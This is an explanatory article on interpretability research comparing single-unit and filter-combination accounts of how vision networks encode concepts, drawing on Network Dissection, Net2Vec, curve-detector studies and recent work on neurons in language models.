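# Whether visual concepts are encoded by single units or by combinations of filters

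## Units, directions and how a concept is matched to them

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of a photograph into a label such as "beagle" or "kitchen". To do this it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, some of which rise and fall with things people have words for, such as table lamps, bicycle wheels or dogs. Some researchers treat such a number as encoding the concept. Others think the concept is encoded in a weighted combination of many numbers, and that a single number that seems to track dogs gives a partial and sometimes misleading view of the concept. The answer affects whether researchers should study a network part by part or find the right combinations first.

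### Layers, units and activation maps

Most of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, each a small block of weights, across its input. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, then usually replaces any negative total with zero (ReLU). Each filter therefore produces one number, called an activation, per position. Together, a filter's activations form a grid called its activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and low values or zeros elsewhere. A *unit* is one filter together with its map. Researchers also call it a channel or a neuron.

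AlexNet, the 2012 network used for most of the early results, has five such layers. The last, conv5, has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 map of values. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, describes a layer's output as a cube in which two dimensions give the position in the image and the third runs through the units. A slice for one unit is that unit's activation map. A slice at one position is a column of 256 numbers, one from each unit, which records everything the layer computed about that position. The column is also a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. Most of the dispute is about whether the axes of this space deserve special attention.

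### Directions, bases and rotations

To show the geometry, suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and three patches of an image produce the invented activations in the left half of this table.

| Patch | Unit A | Unit B | U = 0.6A + 0.8B | V = −0.8A + 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Car | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Grass | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A *direction* is any weighted combination of a layer's units. U, for example, has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on units A and B. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight, so unit A has weights 1 and 0. A *basis* is a set of axes sufficient to locate every point. The units form one, called the neuron basis, and U and V form another. Moving from A and B to U and V is a *rotation*, which turns the axes but leaves the points where they are. Distances therefore stay the same, and in either set of columns the squared distance is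 20 between dog and car and 10 between dog and grass. Rotation also preserves information, since 0.6U − 0.8V gives back unit A exactly.

The rotation does change what someone finds by inspecting one axis at a time. Unit A is highest for the car and unit B for the grass, so someone inspecting single units would report a car unit, a grass unit and no dog unit. The dog scores highest on U, and a cutoff of 4.5 picks out only the dog. If training had produced a network with U and V as its units, the same person would have reported a dog unit.

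Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Dissection* that rotating a layer's output doesn't change how the network classifies any image if the next layer reverses the rotation. Classification performance therefore cannot show whether the original axes are more meaningful than the rotated ones. They tested this separately and found that far fewer concepts matched an axis after a random rotation than before.

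There is also reason to doubt that the axes of a real layer are interchangeable with other directions. The table gives the car a value of −4 on V, which no unit could output after ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as an activation function that acts on each unit separately, sets its axes apart from other directions. By this definition, the units of a convolutional network form a privileged basis. The paper adds that this encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

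### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Checking whether a unit matches "dog" requires images in which somebody has marked the dogs. Bau and colleagues assembled a collection of such labelled images called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"). *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes it again in a longer account of the method. Broden merges five existing datasets into more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. The compilers pooled synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least ten examples.

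| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

The rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words count in more than one category. Labels also overlap within an image, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The last column matters for later comparisons because scene and texture labels have no outline for a unit's map to match.

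Network Dissection then treats each unit as if it were a tool for outlining each concept, and grades the outlines. The procedure involves no training:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the value T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. For a conv5 unit in AlexNet that means roughly 50,000 activations out of 10 million.
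3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in between grid points by interpolation, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of each concept.

The grade is the *intersection over union*, or IoU: the area that the unit's marks and the concept's labels share, divided by the area that either of them covers. For unit *k* and concept *c*, with M for the marked pixels and L for the labelled ones,

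IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where both sums run over all images that carry at least one label from the concept's category. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) restates it as a ratio of probabilities: the chance that the concept is present and the unit active, over the chance that at least one of the two holds.

Suppose we compare a unit with the concept "dog" on three small images. In the first, the dog covers 20 pixels and the unit marks 10, 6 of them on the dog, so the overlap is 6 and the combined area is 24. The second has no dog, but the unit marks 8 pixels of a rug, which adds 8 to the combined area and nothing to the overlap. In the third, a dog covers 18 pixels and the unit marks no pixels, which adds 18 to the combined area. The IoU is 6 / (24 + 8 + 18), or 0.12.

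Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. The imaginary dog unit scores three times the cutoff, even though two thirds of its marks miss the dogs and it covers only 6 of the 38 dog pixels, so "detector" is a generous term. The cutoff is stricter than it looks, however, because the 0.5% rule limits scores. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels scores only 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every mark lands on the concept. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the cutoff affects how many units count as detectors but hardly changes how networks rank.

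When a unit matches several concepts, the method keeps only the one with the highest IoU. It scores a layer by the number of different concepts its units match. A unit that responds to both dogs and wheels is therefore counted under only one of them. A unit that responds to a pattern with no name in Broden gets a low score, however consistent it is, or is given the closest available label. For example, one AlexNet unit that people described as "horizontal lines" was labeled "crosswalk".

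IoU figures from different papers may also not be directly comparable. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) sums over only the images that contain the concept. Under that definition, the rug would no longer lower the dog unit's score, which would rise from 0.12 to 0.14.

### Linear probes and concept vectors

Network Dissection grades units one at a time and leaves open what they could do together. The usual tool for that is a *probe*. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method in a review of its use on language models, a researcher trains a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It learns one weight for each unit and a constant *b*, and computes

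p = σ(*b* + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … )

where the a's are the units' activations and σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result serves as the probability that the concept is present. The list of weights is the *concept vector*, and it defines a direction.

In the two-unit layer, a dog probe might learn the weights 2.4 and 3.2 with a constant of −18. This gives totals of 2 for the dog patch, −6 for the car and −2 for the grass, or probabilities of about 0.88, 0.002 and 0.12. The concept vector (2.4, 3.2) points the same way as U, so the probe has found the direction that no single unit supplied. Fong and Vedaldi, who learn such a vector for each Broden concept, note that choosing a single filter is equivalent to using a vector with one weight set to 1 and the rest to 0. Training difficulties aside, a probe that may use every unit can therefore always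 do at least as well as one restricted to a single unit. The probe is also trained on labels that the network never saw, so it finds what a reader could extract from the layer, which may differ from what the network's later layers extract.

### Four questions in one

"Does this unit encode dogs?" runs together several questions, and one unit can get different answers to them.

The unit is *sufficient* if it alone detects dogs about as well as the whole layer does. The test is to compare its score with that of a probe over all units.

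A unit that responds to dogs may also respond to other things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers generated images to excite it and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. They call such units polysemantic. Fong and Vedaldi treat sufficiency and exclusivity as separate questions, and a unit can have either property without the other. A unit that responds only to poodles is exclusive to dogs but misses most of them. A unit that responds strongly to every dog and weakly to wheels is not exclusive, but it can be sufficient for dogs if the cutoff is high enough. IoU combines both properties in one score, because missed dogs and false alarms both lower it.

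Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses about whether single units match concepts better than other directions in the space do. The first is that most directions match some concept, so a unit that matches "dog" is no more remarkable than a random combination of units that does. They took this as the default because earlier work had found random combinations of units as interpretable as the units themselves. The second is that such matches are unusual, and units match concepts because training settles on a special basis.

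A unit could track dogs perfectly even if later layers ignore it. Scores and probes cannot show whether the network uses the unit, because they only compare activations with labels. Testing this requires following the weights leading out of the unit, or removing the unit and seeing what fails. Olah and colleagues followed the weights out of units that respond to curves. They found that these curve units feed units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes, as one would expect if the network uses them to detect curves.

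Whether a unit lies on a privileged axis is a separate question from whether it responds to only one concept. As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, "a privileged axis does not need to be monosemantic", that is, to have a single meaning. For example, a unit's axis would still be privileged if the unit's activation correlated at 0.4 with dogs and at 0.4 with wheels, while random directions in the same layer rarely passed 0.1 for any concept.

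Here "privileged" describes something measured, whereas Elhage and colleagues use the word for a property of the architecture. De Varda and colleagues distinguish two measured senses. An axis may recur in separately trained networks, which researchers can check without naming any concept, or it may align with a property that people recognise. In the language models they tested, the units' axes did better than random rotations on both measures but fell well short of the best possible rotation. The units' axes in vision networks seem to come closer to the best rotation. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report axes that stay consistent across networks with different architectures and training objectives.

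### Three positions

The single-unit view, put forward by Bau, Zhou and their co-authors, is that training produces axes that match human concepts unusually often, so individual units are meaningful to label. Fong and Vedaldi's filter-combination view is that most concepts need several filters at once, and that a filter often helps to encode several concepts. Elhage and colleagues' mixture view is that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions (superposition), so many units respond to a mixture of unrelated features.

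Researchers who hold these views agree more than the labels suggest. Bau and colleagues expected that a concept would often align with a combination of several units, but they measured single units because they were studying how far a network separates concepts. Olah and colleagues define features as directions, yet report after thousands of hours of inspection that the typical unit is understandable. The single-unit view also still has support. De Varda and colleagues cite a 2026 essay in which Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues that neurons are already "clean" enough to study directly.

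The filter-combination and mixture views are the easiest to confuse, since both deny that a concept belongs to one unit. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes them by comparing the number of features a layer represents with its number of units. If there are no more features than units, the features may lie along other axes at right angles to each other, as U and V do, and a suitable rotation would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this when features outnumber units, because there are too few axes.

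## The case for single units

The case for single units rests on how a network computes. In a plain convolutional network, a layer receives only the outputs of the previous layer's units, and each of its weights applies to one of those outputs. A direction such as 0.6A + 0.8B, where A and B are the outputs of two units, enters the computation only if a later filter happens to weight them that way. In their course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) reason that individual units might be meaningful variables because later layers take them as inputs. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) call the learned filter a convolutional network's basic unit of computation.

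Units are also easy to inspect. A researcher can sort images by how strongly they activate one unit and look at the highest-ranked ones. This doesn't require training a probe, so there is no risk that the concept came from the probe's training. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did use a second network to outline the objects in their test images, but that network had no access to the activations.

Neither point shows that units match human concepts, since a network could work well with units that nobody can describe. The case therefore depends on what researchers have found by examining the units.

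### Object detectors that nobody asked for

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, examined networks trained to classify photographs by scene. Some units responded to particular objects, even though the training labels covered only scenes. The activation maps of these units also showed where the objects were, so a single pass through the network both recognised the scene and located objects in it. The researchers argue that the networks learn to detect objects because scenes consist of objects, and detecting them helps to tell scenes apart.

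In that study, people judged what each unit detected by looking at the image patches that activated it most, a method that allows generous interpretations. Bau, Zhu and colleagues later tested one unit more strictly. They used VGG-16, trained to classify photographs into 365 scene categories. Five of these, including "hangar" and "runway", involve aviation, but none is "airplane", and their photographs don't always contain one. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer still responds to airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09.

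They then tested the unit on ImageNet, a set of object photographs not used in training. A single cutoff on the unit's highest activation separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the match extends beyond the original photographs, although a detector of runways or open sky would also score above chance.

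The 512 units in that layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Scene labels don't seem to be necessary for such matches. The same researchers examined a network that had learned from unlabelled photographs to generate pictures of kitchens, and found 19 units in one layer that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects.

The task still affects which concepts appear. Zhou and colleagues, in their longer account of Network Dissection, found almost no colour units in a network that was trained to colour black-and-white photographs and so never received colour as input. When they retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, one dog unit became a horse unit and another became a cow unit. Horses and cows had become useful to detect because the scene categories include pastures and corrals.

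### Counting the units in AlexNet

To find out how common units like the airplane unit are, Zhou and colleagues examined every convolutional unit of an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. Three people wrote short phrases for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most strongly. Other raters then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable if it was.

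| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Yes votes for human labels | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
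| Yes votes for automatic labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. At conv5, 76% of the units are interpretable, and more than half of those match objects, although the network was trained to recognise scenes.

The last two rows come from a blind comparison of human labels with Network Dissection's automatic ones. Raters saw fifteen images with a unit's patches highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The comparison is biased towards the human labels because it included only units whose human description had passed a check. Within conv5, the automatic labels scored lowest on texture units, at 39%, but on scene units they scored higher than the human labels, 86% to 81%.

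These votes cover only the images that activate a unit most. A unit that responded strongly to dogs and moderately to wheels would count as a dog unit, because no wheels would appear among its top fifteen images.

### Curve detectors

The most thorough search for such a hidden second role covered ten units in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, each at its own preferred angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out that "this unit detects curves" can mean several things. Either curves or something that often appears with them, such as clocks, might cause the response. The unit might respond to curves of any size and colour or only to some, and it might also have another function. They tested these possibilities separately.

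To look for a second function, the researchers generated images that would excite each unit as much as possible, using a procedure that favored differences between the images. Every image still contained curves, whereas the same procedure should produce both cat faces and car fronts for a unit that responds equally to them.

To test weak responses as well as strong ones, Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images from across one unit's range of activations, without seeing the activations. Strong activations reliably came from images with curves, while weak ones, which are far more common, came from a mixture of images. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. This explanation is partly convincing, because when they traced the unit's input back through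 the weights, they found a faint curve in many images labelled as having none. They don't give a figure for how much of the remaining 45% these faint curves explain.

Drawn shapes allowed finer control, and some simple drawings of curves pushed the unit to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour made little difference, and angles excited the unit more as the researchers rounded them into arcs. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

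In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the weights back from the curve units to earlier units for lines and edges to work out how the curve units detect curves. They then used the same algorithm to build a replacement by hand. Olah said in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, with no training. The handmade curve units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of sizes and angles.

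This is the best evidence that a unit's algorithm can be read from its weights. If the earlier units had been arbitrary mixtures, the researchers should not have been able to rebuild anything by reading the weights one unit at a time. However, the published comparison uses drawn curves, and agreement would be harder to achieve on cluttered photographs.

Even here, the set of units is incomplete. *Curve Detectors* shows that the ten units leave gaps in the angles they cover, which other units only partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. This method revealed more curve detectors that had not been apparent from single units.

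### The units without labels

Ten curve units and one airplane unit could be lucky finds in a mostly unreadable network. In his talk, Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1 "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The remaining 70% or so of the network is mostly in the later layers, where one would look for dogs and cars. Some of those units may just have been studied less, but Cammarata, Goh and colleagues also concede that "not every neuron is meaningful".

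The AlexNet counts are more representative than the striking examples because they include every unit. In conv5, 62 of the 256 units (24%) have no accepted description, and in conv2 just over half have none. People could write any phrase, so a limited vocabulary can't be the reason. The striking examples are therefore easier to describe than the average unit, but in four of the five layers most units do have an accepted description.

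The unlabelled units may also matter less to the network's output. When Bau and colleagues removed VGG-16's units one at a time, those that affected many scene categories tended to match concepts better than those that affected one or none.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisited the last layer of InceptionV1, the hardest part of the network to interpret. Cammarata recalls that almost none of its units were easy to interpret, which helped persuade many researchers, himself included, that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now blames faults in the architecture. He reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has ordinary improvements that later networks adopted, with the same size and training data. If other people's judgements of those units agree with his, the units that researchers could not label were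 mostly a defect of one old design. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### Neurons in language models

The other recent arguments for studying single neurons come mainly from research on language models. In that research, a "neuron" is a hidden unit in an MLP block, the part of each layer that computes many values, applies a non-linear function to them, and mixes the results back into the model's running state.

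Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose "are" over "is" after "The parents". They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice, kept the most influential ones, and set all the others to their average activation. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the margin by which the model prefers the right verb, C is the model with only the chosen neurons working normally, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference. About 200 neurons came close to that, which matches what sparse autoencoders achieve. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers took their measurements after the MLP had mixed the neurons together.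 Circuits traced at that point were about 100 times larger.

A small circuit shows that a few neurons are enough for one task, but each may also be used in other tasks. The selection problem also arises here. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model relied on a circuit of 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence about those 23 neurons, but they make up only 9% of the circuit.

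Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons look more muddled than they are when researchers consider only the inputs that make them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

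How well this holds up in larger models is less clear. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize concisely. Its sparsity figures come from one model, in which keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the tested parts raised the prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still grew about twentyfold, so someone trying to interpret the largest model would have far more neurons to examine.

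### The reply to higher-scoring combinations

One objection is that a probe over a whole layer can detect a concept better than the best single unit. Zhou and colleagues reply that Network Dissection measures how *disentangled* a layer is, not how much information it holds. A layer is disentangled to the extent that separate units encode separate concepts.

In the two-unit layer, for example, a probe for dogs does equally well whether the units are A and B or U and V. A high probe score is therefore possible whether each unit encodes a single concept or a mixture of concepts.

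The reply is a good defence of the measurement but also a partial concession, because such scores can't show that the best dog unit contains everything the layer has computed about dogs.

A unit that detects a concept less accurately than a trained probe can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour, at least in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without any training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the same kind of neuron worked about as well as trained methods for changing how a model behaved.

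## The case for filter combinations: Net2Vec and its successors

Fong and Vedaldi begin their case for combinations by arguing that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, has 256 units, while Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts. A layer therefore can't reserve a channel for each concept, so at least part of the encoding must be *distributed*, meaning that several units jointly encode a concept and each unit may help encode several concepts.

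The argument is sound if the network encodes all those concepts, but that is an assumption. A network trained to name objects may not need to distinguish a box office from a ticket counter, though Broden has labels for both. Counting also can't show which concepts have to share units. A layer could encode dogs with one unit and everything else with the remaining 255, so finding out whether dogs need one unit or forty requires measurement.

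### How many filters a class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had already made such a measurement for 20 object classes. They asked whether AlexNet's conv5 contains "grandmother cells", the neuroscientists' name for hypothetical brain cells that respond only to something very specific, such as the face of one's grandmother. By their definition, a grandmother-cell filter for cats must fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else. They pointed out that looking at the ten images that activate a filter most strongly can't establish this, because even if all ten show cats, the filter's response to every other cat is still unknown.

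They used images from PASCAL VOC 2007, in which people have drawn a box around each object. For each box they recorded every filter's highest response, which gave 256 numbers per object. They then scored each filter for each class by its average precision, which is high when ranking the objects by that filter's response puts nearly all members of the class ahead of the other objects. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close to meeting the definition.

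To count the filters that the other classes need, they trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 numbers and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They kept the top few, trained a new classifier on those alone, and compared its average precision with that of the full classifier. The table gives the number of filters needed to reach 50% and 90% of the full classifier's performance for ten of the classes, in a network trained only on ImageNet.

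| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median number of filters needed is 10 to reach half of the whole layer's performance and 40 to reach 90%. For some classes, one to three filters achieve much of that performance, but even the person class needs 15 before its score approaches the whole layer's. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that conv5 has a few filters like grandmother cells and that most of its code is distributed.

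The counts are probably somewhat too high. Ranking filters by weight doesn't always find the best small set, and the researchers tested only certain sizes, such as 45, 50, 80 and 100. A class that needed 81 filters would be recorded as needing 100.

Agrawal and colleagues also took the 50 most useful filters for each class and counted how many each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 would share about 20% of their filters. The real sets had little overlap, although related classes shared more. They treat this as further evidence of a distributed code. The result fits the idea that a class needs a group of filters, but it counts against the idea that most filters serve many unrelated classes, since the groups would then overlap more.

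### How Net2Vec compares one filter with many

Fong and Vedaldi extended the comparison to Broden, mainly using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They tested single filters and combinations of filters on two tasks. *Segmentation* means outlining the concept in the image, which is possible for the 682 concepts with pixel labels. *Classification* means detecting whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It covers 1,189 concepts, excluding eight scene concepts that had no validation images.

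Segmentation works as follows:

1. For each filter, mark the grid positions above its Network Dissection cutoff and enlarge the result to the size of the image.
2. For each concept, calculate every filter's IoU on the training images that contain the concept, and choose the filter with the highest.
3. Using the same training images, learn one weight per filter for the combination.
4. Compare the chosen filter with the combination on validation images that neither has seen.

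The combination computes, at each position,

M = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … )

where m is 1 if the filter is above its cutoff at that position and 0 if not. It marks the position as part of the concept when M is greater than ½. Since there is no added constant, this happens whenever the weights of the active filters add up to more than zero, so the probe is in effect a weighted vote. Suppose that a dog probe gives a weight of 2 to a filter for fur, 1 to a filter for snouts and −3 to a filter for wool. A position where the fur and snout filters are active gets a total of 3 and counts as dog. If the fur and wool filters are active, the total is −1 and the position doesn't count. A single filter has no way to use such evidence against a concept.

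Training has to allow for the fact that most objects are small. If dogs cover 2% of the average dog photograph, a probe that never marks anything is right about 98% of the pixels. Fong and Vedaldi therefore weight the two kinds of pixel differently. With Y as the label (1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere), training minimises

−Σ [αMY + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − Y)]

summed over the pixels and averaged over the images, where 1 − α is the average share of the image that the concept covers. For the dogs, α is 0.98, so a dog pixel counts 49 times as much as a background pixel.

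Fong and Vedaldi call this a cross-entropy loss, but their formula lacks the logarithms. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, reuse the loss and warn that it isn't convex, so training can get stuck at weights that are not the best available. This matters for the failures described below.

Training and scoring both use only images that contain the concept, so the segmentation results only show how well a filter or a combination of filters separates, for example, a dog from the rest of a photograph that contains one.

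The classification probe is an ordinary linear probe that takes as input each filter's average activation over all positions, with no cutoff. Fong and Vedaldi trained it on equal numbers of images with and without the concept and measured its accuracy on a similarly balanced set, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

To see how many filters a concept needs, Net2Vec followed Agrawal and colleagues in ranking the filters by the absolute size of their weights, keeping the top *F*, and training new weights for those alone. For classification, the single filter is the case *F* = 1. This is fair to the single filter in that it gets its own trained weight and constant, but the filter with the largest weight in a combination isn't necessarily the one that does best alone, so the comparison may still favour the combination a little.

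### How much the combinations gain

On average, combinations beat single filters on both tasks. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well, so ties count in its favour.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

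Fong and Vedaldi write that the combination does worse than a single filter for around 10% of concepts. That roughly fits classification, where the share is 10% to 15%, but in segmentation it rises from 8% at conv1 to 24% at conv5, where a single filter outlined the concept better than all 256 filters together for about 166 of the 682 concepts.

Since a combination could always copy the best filter, these failures must come from the training. Fong and Vedaldi attribute them to two causes. Some concepts had very few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, and the weights overfitted to them. Others covered less than 1% of the image on average. Such small concepts make the size-weighted loss unstable and are hard to outline at conv5, where one cell of the 13 by 13 grid covers 0.6% of the image. The first explanation has good support in classification, where 103 of the 133 failures at conv5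 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images, and all but one involved concepts with fewer than 100.

Where combinations outperformed single filters, they raised IoU by up to 0.4 and classification accuracy by up to 0.5. Performance on colours improved by up to four times, even though one would expect single filters to be enough for such simple concepts, especially since the early layers have many units that people describe by colour. Fong and Vedaldi infer that even when a filter is specific to a concept, it doesn't fully encode that concept.

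The number of filters needed to reach the best score varied by category and task:

| Task | Where performance peaks or levels off |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects, 128 for colours |
| Classification | about 15 filters for scenes, 50 or fewer for most other categories |

The encoding of objects and parts is distributed, but mostly over a group of 8 or 16 filters, which is only 3% to 6% of conv5. The figure of 8 may be too low, though. Scores for parts and materials fell when the probe received more filters, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training, so with better training the probe might have benefited from more than 8.

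Fong and Vedaldi show in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that the curves also differ between classes. Scores for aeroplanes and sofas kept improving as the probe received more filters. Scores for birds and cows peaked at a small number of filters and then declined slightly. Bottles and chairs scored poorly throughout and got worse after the first filter, perhaps because Broden takes its images of them from more than one dataset.

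The result for cows is surprising, because Agrawal and colleagues found that it took 100 filters to reach 90% of full performance on cows. But they used the filters to tell cows from the other 19 classes, including sheep and horses, whereas the segmentation probe only has to separate a cow from its surroundings. The number of filters needed for "cow" may depend on the task and the standard of success.

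Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on VGG-16, GoogLeNet and five self-supervised AlexNets, which had learned without human labels, for example from the sounds that accompany a video. Combinations improved on single filters five- to sixfold in the self-supervised networks and two- to fourfold in the supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way. This is plausible, but a ratio can also be large because the single filter scores very low, and a sixfold gain from 0.01 to 0.06 is still a poor result.

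### Filters that serve several concepts

The counting argument also implies that filters must encode more than one concept. If Broden's classification concepts were spread evenly, each of the 64 filters in this AlexNet's conv1 would encode about 19, and each of the 256 in conv5 about 5. The actual distribution is uneven. About 15% of conv1 filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, while many filters in later layers weren't the best for any.

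The best filter for a concept may still match it poorly. Of the 64 filters in conv1, one was the best for 44 concepts. Its IoU was 0.22 for "bird feeder" and 0.10 for "red", but only 0.02 for "person" and zero to four decimal places for "forklift". Its being the best filter for those last two concepts is not evidence that it encodes them.

A stricter test is whether a filter outlines several concepts reasonably well. Fong and Vedaldi list 13 conv5 filters with an IoU above 0.15 for two or more concepts on both the training and validation images. These are six of them, with their validation scores.

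| Filter | Concepts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 109 | dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
| 111 | silver screen 0.24, TV monitor 0.17, screen 0.17, monitor 0.15 |
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 55 | tunnel 0.21, washer 0.18 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Filter 66 appears to respond to the torso of a farm animal, so the labels sheep, horse and cow each fit it in part. Filter 111 is hardly a case of different concepts sharing a filter, because its four labels are nearly synonyms. The images that activate filter 248 share a circular, swirling pattern, although its labels look unrelated. Fong and Vedaldi themselves suggest that such filters may respond to something coherent that has no clear human label.

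This evidence shows that filters and dictionary words divide up the visual world differently. It is weaker evidence that individual filters respond to mixtures of unrelated things. A defender of single units could accept all of it by labelling filter 66 "farm animal torso", but would have to give up the claim that "sheep" has its own filter. To recognise a sheep, the network would need to combine filter 66 with others, such as one that responds to wool.

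### Images that the best filter misses

A filter's overall IoU can hide how often the filter fails, because the score pools all the images and a few large successes can make up for many misses. Fong and Vedaldi also calculated IoU separately for each image. For dogs and trains, the best single filter scored zero on many images, often because none of its activations passed the cutoff.

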